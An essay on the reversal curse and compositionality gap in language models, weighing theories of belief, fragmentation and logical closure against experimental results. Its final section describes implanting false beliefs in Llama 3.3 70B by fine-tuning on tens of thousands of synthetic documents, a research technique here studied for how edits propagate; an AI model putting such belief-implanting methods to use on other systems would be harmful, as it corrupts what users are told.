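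Training data probably explains much of the improvement on well-known facts, since the models that Zhu and colleagues trained did about equally well in both directions when the text stated a fact in both orders. Models trained on more text will answer more reversed questions, but they won't necessarily get better at reversing a fact that the text states in only one order. Adding parameters doesn't give a model the practice in predicting the name that Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary.

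Looping, or running the same layers more than once, is unlikely to fix the reversal curse either. It can help with a two-hop question because the model has already learned both look-ups, and a second pass lets it do them in order. But if a model has learned only to go from Daphne Barrington to her film, a second pass does not give it a look-up from the film to Barrington. The model could in principle use extra passes to check candidates one by one, but a few passes would not get far through a long list of names. This is a prediction from the mechanism, and nobody seems to have tested it.

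### Which version of the claim holds

The claim that size makes no difference to the compositionality gap holds only for ordinary transformers and facts that they have not practised combining. In commercial models, the gap on familiar facts has shrunk, and it has shrunk faster between generations than it did with size in Llama 3. In Astra, the gap has vanished for look-ups in the prompt, at least up to ten hops. It may also have nearly vanished for two-hop questions about well-known stored facts, since Astra answered the three-step question about Belgrade every time, but nobody has published Astra's gap on a large two-hop test. The gap remains on longer chains of stored facts.

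No published result shows that more parameters reduce the reversal curse when a model learns a fact in one order only and must answer immediately. In everyday use the failure has become much less common, as GPT-5's 9-point difference between direct and reversed questions suggests. It is probably most common for facts that few people have written about.

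## Whether a wrong answer shows a missing belief

In 2023 GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues observed only its answers, and concluding from them that GPT-4 lacked a belief requires a theory of belief. Schwarz makes a similar point about people in *Logical omniscience*. "Credence", or degree of belief, is a theoretical term, and we observe only things like someone saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" or making a stupid move at chess. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted. The main theories disagree about whether GPT-4 lacked the belief.

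### Belief as a pattern of responses

Dispositionalists hold that believing something means tending to act and react in certain ways. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, in which people who believe that P tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. The definition does not mention what goes on inside the believer.

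Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, applies this approach to language models. He thinks genuine belief also involves conscious experience, so he defines a substitute, written belief*, that leaves consciousness out. Roughly, a model has the belief* that P if it meets these conditions:

- It consistently states P when someone asks about P directly.
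- It often uses P when P bears on something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies P, claims not to know P, or denies something that straightforwardly follows from P and its other beliefs*.
- When P and its other beliefs* straightforwardly imply some Q that matters to its answer, it commonly states Q or gets closer to stating it.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

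When asked directly, GPT-4 said that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When asked for Pfeiffer's son, it replied that it lacked the information, though the answer follows easily from what it had said. But one bad answer is only a small part of the behavior that bears on whether GPT-4 believed the fact. It would presumably have corrected an essay that gave Cruise a different mother, and it could reverse the fact when the fact was in its prompt.

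Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, calls such mixed cases "in-between" believing, where neither ascribing nor denying the belief is quite right. One of his examples is a person who sincerely judges that all races are equally intelligent but is disposed to act otherwise. For belief*, Schwitzgebel recommends asking whether the ascription is good enough for the purpose at hand. A biographer of Cruise could safely treat GPT-4 as believing P, but someone who found the name Mary Lee Pfeiffer on an old photograph and wanted to identify her family could not.

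His conditions require much less than deductive closure, since they cover only straightforward consequences and allow for lapses, but he judged in 2025 that models did not generally meet them. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Newer models make fewer such mistakes. A failed reversal would still count against a model, because the reversed statement is among the most straightforward consequences of the original.

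### Belief as something stored

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal representation. Ludwig's lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!* summarise the best-known version, by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On Fodor's account, thinking uses a language-like inner code, and a belief is a sentence in that code that is kept in a "belief box" and plays a causal role in thinking.

If models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues concluded, Fodor's account seems to imply that GPT-4 believed one sentence and not the other, because it had an entry leading from Cruise to Pfeiffer and none leading back. But one could also identify a belief by its content. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise" are true in exactly the same circumstances, so on this way of counting, GPT-4 had the belief but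 lacked a way to reach it. Knowing how many entries a model has doesn't tell us which way of counting is right.

Nobody has directly observed that GPT-4 lacks the entry, either. Coda-Forno's team examined models that had learned to answer in both directions. Our only evidence that GPT-4 lacks the entry is its wrong answer, which is the same evidence the dispositionalist uses.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that language models have internal representations of the world. One of their main examples is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers trained a separate program to read the model's activations, the temporary numbers it computes during a forward pass, and the program could tell whether each square was black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein place representations in these activations,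 not in the weights. On that reading, a stored fact is only a disposition to form a representation, which brings the representational view close to the dispositional one. GPT-4 would form a representation of Pfeiffer when prompted with Cruise, but apparently not the other way round.

"Emergent World Representations" also addresses the objection that models merely memorise. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, and a model trained on games from three of these openings did equally well on games from the fourth. This is good evidence that the model learned something general about Othello. It is little evidence of how models handle facts about people, where models with far more training fail to generalise from "A is B" to "B is A".

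Other recent work is more willing to ascribe beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* finds that almost all the theories it surveys suggest that language agents, systems built around a language model, can have beliefs and desires. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) urges more caution about demanding mental states such as consciousness than about beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein stop short of ascribing beliefs to models, because they think it is still open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Even if models have beliefs, researchers still have to determine which ones. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) say that research on measuring those beliefs lacks a unified theory, and propose conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like.

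### Belief relative to a question

In *Fragmentation and information access* (2019), the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a man named Jack who has the same trouble as GPT-4. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he struggles and cannot answer.

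If Jack believes that the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should fail both. Elga and Rayo conclude that we have to say what information a person can access under which conditions, which they do with an "access table". Here is one for GPT-4.

| What GPT-4 has to do | Relevant information available to it |
|---|---|
| Name Tom Cruise's mother | Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
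| Name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | None |
| Name her son, with the fact about Cruise in the prompt | Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |

This is a form of fragmented belief, in which an agent's beliefs are split into parts that guide it in different situations. Elga and Rayo trace the idea to David Lewis's 1982 paper "Logic for Equivocators" and to Stalnaker's 1984 work. In an example they adapt from Lewis, a man treats a London street as running east–west when he walks to the area and north–south when he goes by train. Stalnaker argued that each of a person's actions can be rational because a coherent picture of the world guides it, even if no single picture guides them all.

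The table contains more information than the label "in-between". Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks bearded men out of police line-ups but helps an artist draw a beardless man, and a second witness who does the reverse. "Confused about the beard" describes both equally well, although they will behave differently. The GPT-3 experiments found a real example of this. After learning facts with the name first, GPT-3 could often go from the name to the description but never back, and with the description first it was the other way round. Saying that GPT-3 "partly believes" both sets of facts doesn't predict which question it will fail.

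Elga and Rayo consider saying that an agent simply believes something if it can access the information under at least one condition. They reject this in favour of a looser test, on which the table must predict enough of the behaviour that people associate with the belief. In the benchmark by Calderon and colleagues, a model "encodes" a fact if it succeeds once in a setting like the original text, but "knows" the fact only if it answers every test question correctly in both directions. A model that fails every reversed question therefore knows none of the facts by this standard, even if it encodes all of them.

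A standard objection to access tables is that one could add a row for every question an agent might face, which would turn the table into a list of behaviours that explains none of them. Elga and Rayo answer that the rows should be as coarse as they can be while still predicting what the agent does. Calderon's team compared questions worded closely to the source with natural rewordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect, but direction made a difference in 12 of the 13 models. For these facts, the results give some support to using separate rows for each direction but not for each phrasing.

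### What fragmentation does to deductive closure

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give a short argument for why a single, unified state of belief causes trouble. Let $q(A)$ be an agent's confidence in a sentence $A$. The agent respects the entailment from $A$ to $B$ if $q(A) \le q(B)$. It would be natural to require that a rational agent respect obvious entailments and to excuse it from the rest. But take a long proof in which every step is obvious, from $A_1$ to $A_2$ and so on to $A_n$. Respecting each step gives

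$$q(A_1) \le q(A_2) \le \cdots \le q(A_n),$$

so the agent also respects the entailment from $A_1$ to $A_n$, however hard it is to see. With only one state of belief, an agent that gets everything obvious right gets everything right.

Their solution is to give the agent several states, one per row of the table. Each state is coherent and contains all the logical consequences of its contents, but the agent as a whole is not logically closed. As the agent's attention moves, new batches of obvious information become available.

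This describes two-hop questions with a chain of thought rather well, since writing "John Lennon" puts the model in a condition where the fact about Yoko Ono is available. It fits reversal less well. Elga and Rayo represent information as a set of possible worlds, and the fact about Cruise's mother picks out the same worlds whichever name comes first. The model therefore has one piece of information that it can use for one purpose but not another, rather than two pieces to combine, and attending to Pfeiffer doesn't make that information available. Elga and Rayo also require rational agents to be competent with obvious logic in each condition, and a model that can't reverse a fact fails that requirement too.

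*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from another approach to limited access, which concerns how a thinker processes representations. Some two-hop failures look more like failures of processing. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly after a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which added computation but no new information.

### Implicit and explicit belief

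In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque published a logic that distinguished implicit from explicit belief. In his terms GPT-4 implicitly believed that Pfeiffer's son was Cruise, provided that it also believed that Cruise was male. This tells us little, because implicit belief is deductively closed by definition. A model that believes the axioms of arithmetic also implicitly believes every theorem that follows from them, so the term doesn't distinguish a trivial reversal from a theorem nobody has proved.

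Explicit belief has the opposite problem if it requires a stored entry. Elga and Rayo borrow an analogy from Rohit Parikh, in which book buyers care that a book ships quickly, not whether it came from a warehouse or was printed to order. Similarly, a model that could work out Pfeiffer's son in a single forward pass would be as useful as one that had stored the answer. To predict a model's answers, we need to know whether it can reach a fact immediately, only by reasoning in writing, or not at all. In the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested, 10% to 20% of facts were available only with written reasoning.

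### Whether a model might know and not say

Berglund and colleagues warned that GPT-4 might have known who Pfeiffer's son was but predicted that a typical writer would not. In that case, its failure to name him would not be evidence that it lacked the belief.

This is a reasonable worry about any single answer, but it makes a prediction about probabilities. Suppose that a model has the fact and gives probability $w$ to the text coming from someone who knows it. An informed writer gives the right name $n$ after the description $d$, and an uninformed one is no more likely to give $n$ than some other name $n_r$. Then, approximately,

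$$P(n \mid d) - P(n_r \mid d) \approx w.$$

Even a very small $w$ would be detectable. The smallest GPT-3 model gave the random name an average log-probability of −10.3, which is a probability of about 0.003%. If the model had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000 to the writer knowing the answer, the right name would have been about four times as likely as the random one, but it was slightly less likely. The model could therefore have a hidden belief about the composer only if it was certain that nobody writing about *Abyssal Melodies* knew who composed it, even though it had been trained on 30 documents by people who did.

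That argument covers invented people. For GPT-4 and Pfeiffer there are only sampled answers, so the possibility that it held back remains open.

The difference matters in practice because some tests for lying compare what a model says with what it believes. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) points out that concepts such as deception are useful only if a model's elicited beliefs predict its behaviour, and finds that ascribing beliefs to models can be a useful abstraction. But a tester who elicited GPT-4's belief by asking who Cruise's mother is, and was then told that it didn't know who Pfeiffer's son is, might mistake an honest failure for a lie.

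### Picking the answer from a list

People often recognise an answer that they can't recall. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can too. They fine-tuned six chat models on facts about Berglund's invented people, then tested each fact with an open question and a multiple-choice question with four options. The open-question scores measure how many of the right words appeared in the answer, and random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

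| Order in training | The question gives | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | The name | 94% | 72% |
| Name first | The description | 3% | 78% |
| Description first | The description | 86% | 31% |
| Description first | The name | 5% | 28% |

After training on facts that put the name before the description, Llama almost never produced the name when given the description, but it usually picked the right name from a list. Lin and colleagues take this as a counterexample to the claim that models can't understand that A and B are the same. They think the reversal curse is more likely a weakness in backward recall.

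With description-first facts, Llama could name Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* when asked directly, but it did little better than chance when choosing among four names. The other five models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 showed the same pattern.

To find out why, the researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models nearly always began with a name, even when the question gave a description. Asked to match the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* with one of four names, one model wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose him, which was wrong. Starting from a name works for name-first facts, because the model can take each name on the list and recall the description in the order it learned. It doesn't help the model recall description-first facts.

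So the correct choices don't require a fact that the model can use in both directions. They also can't be explained just by names and descriptions having appeared together in training, since that was also true of the facts the models failed on. The much stronger models that Calderon's team tested may also have found reversed answers by working forwards from the options. A multiple-choice question is another condition in the access table, with its own results, and does not reveal what the model "really" believes.

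### People and other animals

People show a mild version of the failure when they try to think of an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo use this puzzle because nearly every adult speaker knows the word "dreamt" and how to spell it. Speakers can easily name the last two letters of "dreamt", but it can take them minutes to find the word from those letters.

Calderon and colleagues compare the models' failures with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are confident that they know something but can't produce it. Thinking about related things often helps them recall it, much as written reasoning helped GPT-5 with reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues also mention the feeling of knowing, in which people predict that they would recognise an answer they can't recall. This resemblance is looser, because they measured whether models recall and recognise facts but didn't ask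 the models to predict which ones they would recognise. They don't claim that models remember the way people do.

The tip-of-the-tongue comparison also fails for facts that appeared in a model's training data in only one order. A person struggling to recall a neighbour's name would normally favour the right name over a random one, but in the GPT-3 experiments the model was no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

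The closest human counterpart to that probability test is a brain-imaging study by van Kerkoerle and colleagues, *Brain areas for reversible symbolic reference*. Over three days, the study presented 31 adults with four pairs of a picture and a spoken nonsense word, 24 times per pair and always in the same order within the pair. In the scanner, some pairs then appeared in reverse, with either the right or the wrong partner. A stronger brain response to the wrong partner means that the person expected the right one. The adults showed this stronger response in both directions, with no detectable difference between the directions.

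Two macaques given the same training showed no sign of having learned the pairs. After two more weeks and about 960 presentations per pair, they were surprised by wrong partners, but only when the pairs appeared in the learned order. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the words with abstract shapes and tied the pictures to rewards. Three macaques, one of them from the first experiment, learned the pairs in three days but still did not reverse them.

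In this respect macaques, unlike people, resemble language models, though the evidence is limited because so few animals were tested. The reviewers at *eLife*, which published the study, called the human evidence solid but the macaque evidence incomplete, because it is hard to quantify how the two species differ in learning and experience. Van Kerkoerle's team also describe a study of 20 baboons by Chartier and Fagot that points the same way. The baboons learned pairs of shapes to above 80% accuracy but dropped to 54% when the pairs were reversed, where chance was 50%. They then relearned the reversed pairs slightly better when the shapes kept their original partners, so some of the original learning had carried over.

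The human result concerns a few new pairs, and the participants never had to recall anything, so it doesn't show that Jack could name the person in 23-H. It suggests that people who can't recall a fact in reverse usually still have an association that runs both ways. Models trained in one order seem to lack that association.

Some animals are exceptions, including a well-trained California sea lion and a beluga whale that reversed new pairs spontaneously. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues suggest that extensive practice with pairs in both directions may have taught such animals to reverse new ones. Similarly, Wang and Sun trained models that learned to reverse new facts after seeing facts about thousands of other entities in both directions. Berglund's GPT-3 models had only 30 such facts to learn from. The names in their training data were also ordinary strings of tokens, and Wang and Sun's standard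 transformer failed to learn reversal from names in that form.

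## The argument against treating models as logically closed believers

People who rely on a language model seldom ask which theory of belief it satisfies. They see that it gets a fact right and assume that it will also get the obvious consequences right, which amounts to treating it as a logically closed believer. The argument against doing so has five steps:

1. A model that answers a single-fact question correctly believes the fact.
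2. A logically closed believer also believes whatever follows from its beliefs.
3. Such a believer would answer the joined or reversed question correctly.
4. Models often answer it wrongly, so they are not logically closed believers.
5. The failures persist as models grow, so the assumption of closure will also mispredict more capable models.

The statement about closed believers is a definition and needs no evidence. The other steps do.

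A model's right answer to a single-fact question is fair evidence that it believes the fact, although the answer could be a lucky guess. Yu and colleagues kept only facts that a model gave in several wordings, and some models still failed to combine them. A defender of closure could reply that a model believes a fact only if it also gives the fact's consequences. Models would then count as closed, but one could find out what a model believed only by testing those consequences first, so the assumption would predict nothing.

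The argument assumes that a model will give an answer it believes, and one might object that the model could be withholding it. This is very unlikely for the invented people, because the right name was no more probable than a random one. One might also object that some beliefs come to mind more slowly than others. But a closed believer doesn't have to work out that Yoko Ono is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*, because it already believes this along with the two facts that entail it. Closure gives no reason why this belief should be harder to produce than those two.

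The evidence that models answer wrongly is strongest for invented facts, where models scored at chance on two-hop questions and near zero on reversed ones. For real facts, the results depend on the model and the question. Closure allows no exceptions, so one clear failure refutes it. How well closure predicts what a model will say depends on how common the failures are.

The claim about more capable models has the weakest support. The compositionality gap has shrunk between generations, and nobody has published a controlled reversal test on a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. The argument shows that current models are not logically closed. It gives good reason to expect that models will keep having trouble with facts they learned in one order, but not that the compositionality gap will stay this large.

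### Small doubts do not add up to a large gap

Someone might defend closure by saying that a model is slightly unsure of each fact and that these doubts accumulate. But two facts believed at 95% leave their conjunction at 90% or more, because the chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of the two separate chances:

$$P(A \wedge B) \;\ge\; P(A) + P(B) - 1 = 0.90.$$

The figure is 0.90 if the two errors never happen together, about 0.9025 if they are independent, and 0.95 if they always happen together.

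Bonzio, Cevolani and Flaminio study how probable each of a series of propositions must be for a rational agent to believe their conjunction. By the bound above, if two facts are each 97.5% probable, their conjunction is at least 95% probable. But answering a two-hop question requires only that one candidate be more likely than the others. A believer who is 90% sure that both facts about *Imagine* are true can give all the other possible spouses at most 10% combined, so Yoko Ono is still easily the best answer.

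The bound implies that if a model's doubt about each fact is $\varepsilon$, the combination fails at most $2\varepsilon$ of the time. Doubt can therefore explain a compositionality gap of $g$ only if the model's doubt about each fact is at least $g/2$.

| Case | Compositionality gap | Highest confidence in each fact that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 405 billion parameters | 39% | 80.5% |
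| Best models on SOCRATES when the bridge was a year | 95% | 52.5% |
| Invented couples, such as Russ and Hay | About 100% | 50% |

These confidences are implausibly low for facts the models had just answered correctly, and the models that learned about the invented couples could recall the individual facts almost without error.

The same check works on counts of right answers, without assuming anything about a model's confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of single-fact questions correctly. If two-hop questions draw on each of these facts equally often, at most 0.6% of them include a fact that the model misses. When it had to answer two-hop questions immediately, it got fewer than a third of them right.

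Accumulated doubt excuses failures on long chains of facts better than failures on short ones. At 95% confidence per fact, the guaranteed minimum confidence in the conclusion falls to 50% for ten facts and to zero for twenty. For the six-step question about the Danube and Einstein's birthplace, the minimum is still 70%, but GPT-6 Astra answered that question correctly 20% of the time.

For reversal the excuse is not available at all, since a coherent believer gives "A is B" and "B is A" the same probability.

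One could object that the bound judges models by another ideal, since requiring coherent degrees of belief is itself a form of logical omniscience, as Skipper and Bjerring point out in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*. But the excuse that doubts accumulate depends on the same ideal, because they accumulate in an orderly way only if an agent's confidence obeys the laws of probability. An agent could be 95% sure of each of two facts and 5% sure of their conjunction, but nobody would call that agent a closed believer.

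### Nobody is logically closed

A more serious reply is that the conclusion is true of everyone, so we learn little about models from it. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1981) that no finite creature could satisfy deductive closure, even with the resources of the whole galaxy. Economists sometimes defend perfect rationality by comparing it with the ideal gas laws, which are nearly right about real gases. Cherniak thought a better comparison in many situations was the discarded phlogiston theory of burning.

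Hoek notes in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that an ideally rational person would have no reason to buy a calculator, because they would already know the answer to every sum. A failure of closure is therefore interesting only if it involves an inference that ordinary believers usually make.

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, gives two reasons why a sensible person would not even try to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. First, logic describes what follows from what, whereas reasoning is the revision of beliefs. Someone who believes $p$ and "if $p$ then $q$" may notice that $q$ is absurd and give up $p$ instead of accepting $q$. Second, trivial consequences would waste the mind's limited room. According to *In Defense of Clutter* (2022), many epistemologists have been inclined to accept this second point or something like it.

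Neither reason excuses the reversal curse. Avoiding clutter is a good reason for a model not to store "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" next to the original sentence, but the model should still produce Hawthorne's name when someone asks who the composer is, because the question has made the consequence useful. Harman accepts that people implicitly believe endless trivial things, such as that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003, and these beliefs take up no room because they follow obviously from explicit ones.

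A logically closed believer could fail to draw a conclusion from an edited fact if it rejected that fact. For example, a model that has learned that Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia might still say that her country's language is Russian because it has rejected the new claim. But it should then stop asserting the claim, and the models in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* repeated their new facts 97% to 100% of the time.

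### The preface paradox

Closure would also be bad advice in some cases. In the preface paradox, an author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but also believes, from experience with earlier books, that this one contains a mistake somewhere. Both attitudes are reasonable, yet the author's beliefs cannot all be true. If those beliefs were closed, the author would have to believe both that the book was free of errors and that it was not. Harman concludes that a rational person who knows they are fallible will have inconsistent beliefs in this sense.

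The paradox depends on the number of claims. Suppose a book makes 300 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The chance that all are true is only about 5%, so the author should expect an error. With two such claims, the chance that both are true is 98%. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, makes the same point about belief sets. A person can reasonably say that some of their beliefs are false when "some" ranges over everything they believe, but it is plainly irrational to assert $p$ and $q$ and add that one of these two is false.

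A two-hop question involves only two facts and a reversed question only one, so neither clutter nor the risk of hidden error gives a believer a reason to withhold the conclusion. The inference is also well within a large model's capacity. Small inferences are therefore a fair test, even though full closure is not.

### Minimal rationality

Cherniak replaces closure with the minimal inference condition, which requires an agent to make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that seem useful to it given its beliefs and desires. If we required no inferences, any behaviour would be compatible with any beliefs, and we could predict nothing by attributing beliefs to an agent. We can't require all of them either, because then no human would have beliefs.

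The philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could fix a standard between these extremes. Cherniak answered that the particular agent's psychology does, including how hard it finds each inference and which beliefs it is thinking about. In one of his examples, someone has in mind both that their trumpet playing angers the landlord and that they are playing now. It would be bizarre for them not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. The lapse is more forgivable if they have to recall one of the two beliefs.

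A model's in-context facts correspond roughly to the beliefs a person is thinking about, and its stored facts to the person's other beliefs. By this comparison, a two-hop failure with stored facts looks like an ordinary lapse. Cherniak's 1983 paper describes Jones, who proves at different stages of a long derivation that $a = b$ and that $b = c$, and later can't work out whether $a = c$. We don't say that Jones never believed the two premises, because we understand he wasn't thinking about both together. Cherniak's Smith knows that flames ignite gasoline but uses a lit match to look into a gasoline tank. Cherniak suggests that Smith has filed the match under sources of light. The compositionality gap is similarly poor evidence that a model lacks the two separate beliefs, which supports the first step of the argument.

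Jones's excuse doesn't extend to reversal, which involves only one belief. People sometimes fail to retrieve a single belief, as Jack does with his neighbour in 23-H, but an occasional lapse is very different from failing to reverse nearly every fact learned in a given order. However, the minimal inference condition applies to an agent's inferences as a whole, so a model that fails at reversal can still satisfy it by drawing other consequences.

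Cherniak's approach also suggests that we should not rank inferences for a model by how hard people find them. Going from "A is B" to "B is A" is among the easiest inferences for people. For a transformer, the difficulty depends on the order of the training sentence, whether the training text used a fact as the second step of an inference, and the layers in which the model can look the fact up. A theory of which inferences are feasible for a model has to start from these factors.

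### How many one-step inferences to demand

Hoek warns that the natural compromise of requiring a believer to make every one-step inference can collapse into full closure. Each conclusion becomes a premise for the next step, so the believer must also believe whatever follows in any number of steps. Hoek avoids this by requiring only inferences that take no effort at all, such as getting from "John is nasty, brutish and short" to "John is short". Joe, who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs, need not believe that it holds 156 eggs, because the multiplication takes some effort.

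Closing a set of identities under reversal at most doubles it, because reversing "A is B" gives "B is A", and reversing that gives the original sentence again. Joining has no such limit. Once a model has joined two facts to get from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono, it can join the result to her birthplace, and a set that is closed under joining includes the answers to chains of every length. Requiring a believer to reverse identities is therefore modest, but a requirement to join facts needs a limit on how much effort the believer must make.

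### Closure within a thinking budget

One can build that limit into the definition. Let $b$ be the number of tokens that may come between a question and its answer, and let $B_b$ be the set of statements that the model reliably gives as answers within that budget. $B_0$ then contains what it can say immediately. Choose a set of inference rules $R$, such as joining two facts or reversing one. The model is closed under $R$ at budget $b$ when

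$$\text{if } p_1,\ldots,p_n \in B_0 \text{ and } q \text{ follows by one use of a rule in } R, \text{ then } q \in B_b.$$

With $b = 0$, the conclusions go back into $B_0$ and serve as new premises, so the requirement becomes closure under any number of steps. With a positive budget, a conclusion may be available only after some work. It then does not enter $B_0$ as a new premise, and Hoek's collapse does not occur. In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper look for a model of such agents, who are logically competent but not omniscient.

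No real model will always meet the condition, so it is more useful to measure the share of one-step consequences that appear in $B_b$. The compositionality gap is one minus this share for inferences that join facts, at a budget of zero. A single gap figure is therefore one point on a curve of gap against budget. The budget includes meaningless filler tokens because they also help.

The compositionality gap and the reversal curse differ greatly in how the number of tokens needed to overcome them grows with the number of stored facts. To join two stored facts, a model usually needs only enough tokens to write the bridge entity, whether it has stored a thousand facts or a billion. Longer chains need a few more tokens per hop. With these extra tokens, strong models are nearly closed under joining, as Opus 4.5's score of 96.8% on chains of two to four facts shows.

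To reverse a fact that it learned in one order, a model may have to search through the candidates, at about 20 tokens each. Searching through all 100,000 invented people in *Physics of Language Models* would take two million tokens. A model can be closed under reversal within a practical token limit only if there are few candidates or if it tends to generate the right one early. Unlike joining facts, which takes a fixed number of tokens, reversal takes more tokens as the number of possible answers grows.

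### Whether the ideal is at fault

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied differently in the forum discussion of the reversal curse, suggesting that if a system falls short of an ideal without performing worse at anything that matters, the shortfall may be evidence against the ideal. Gwern cited Wittgenstein's remark that finding a contradiction in arithmetic would only prove that an arithmetic with a contradiction can be very useful. Gwern added that if logic were so valuable, people would use older AI systems built from explicit logical rules, such as Cyc, instead of language models.

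Full closure does seem to be the wrong ideal, and Cherniak and Harman rejected it long before language models existed. But that doesn't justify treating models as closed. If closure is the wrong ideal for a language model, that is another reason not to use it to predict the model's answers.

Gwern's reply does raise the question of how much harm the failures do. Berglund and colleagues doubted that the reversal curse does much harm on ordinary tasks, and two-hop questions are easy for models that can reason in writing. The harm is clearest when someone changes a fact in a model and relies on the consequences to change with it.

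### Training a model towards closure

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to build closure into training. The paper calls a model coherent if the statements it assigns high probability are compatible with each other. It calls a model complete if, whenever the model assigns high probability to $P$ and $P$ implies $Q$, the model also assigns high probability to $Q$. It calls a model closed if it is both coherent and complete. Because completeness concerns one premise at a time, a complete model could still fail to combine two facts that it holds separately.

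Their method exploits the fact that models draw consequences much better from a statement in the prompt than from one in their weights. It starts from a seed statement, such as the false claim that country music originated in the United Kingdom. The model writes other statements that the seed implies or contradicts, and estimates how likely each is to be true. The method then considers every way $T$ of labelling the statements true or false, and chooses

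$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j),$$

where $p(t_j \mid r_j)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $t_j$ for statement $r_j$. The factor $c(T)$ is 1 if the labels respect all the implications and contradictions, and 0 otherwise. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the model on the statements that came out true. If the seed comes from a trusted source, they fix its label as true in advance.

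The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. The last two rows use edits from MQuAKE, and their scores are for multi-hop questions whose answers the edits should change. For these rows, the last column gives the best version of the method.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Deductive Closure Training |
|---|---|---|
| Facts taught from child to parent, asked in reverse | 2.2% | 48.3% |
| Facts taught from person to description, asked in reverse | 3.7% | 10.7% |
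| Facts taught from description to person, asked in reverse | 3.0% | 15.7% |
| Consequences of 10 edits | 0.7% | 41.7% |
| Consequences of 1,000 edits | 4.1% | 15.4% |

The model also became more consistent when it generated its own seeds. The researchers gave it 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the US and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which it accepted both claims fell from 34.4% before training to 19.2% afterwards.

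These are real gains for a small model, but it is still far from logically closed. The method used only one layer of implications. If every statement had ten consequences worth learning, three layers would add more than 1,000 statements for each original fact. Harman's worry about clutter therefore applies to training too, since each added statement takes compute, and someone has to choose which consequences to train on.

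### Whether an edited fact changes what follows from it

Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained model without retraining it from scratch. It is a good test of closure because researchers know which fact is new and which answers should change. A logically closed believer that learns of a new British prime minister also changes its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is.

The most encouraging results come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught 24 false facts, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B, including that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out.

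After fine-tuning on 40,000 varied synthetic documents, the model usually gave answers consistent with the false fact, even when the question was several steps removed from it. A method that makes targeted changes to the weights did much worse, often implanting one aspect of the false fact without the rest.

The documents may have supplied some of the inferences, however, because the researchers generated them from a long description of a world in which the fact was true, and that description included some of the fact's implications. The model could also work out an estimate in writing, so the test measured closure with a generous reasoning budget.

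Even then, models were inconsistent about beliefs that clashed with basic knowledge. A model edited to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it. The edit had changed the model's answers in one situation but not in the other, as the fragmented view of belief would predict.

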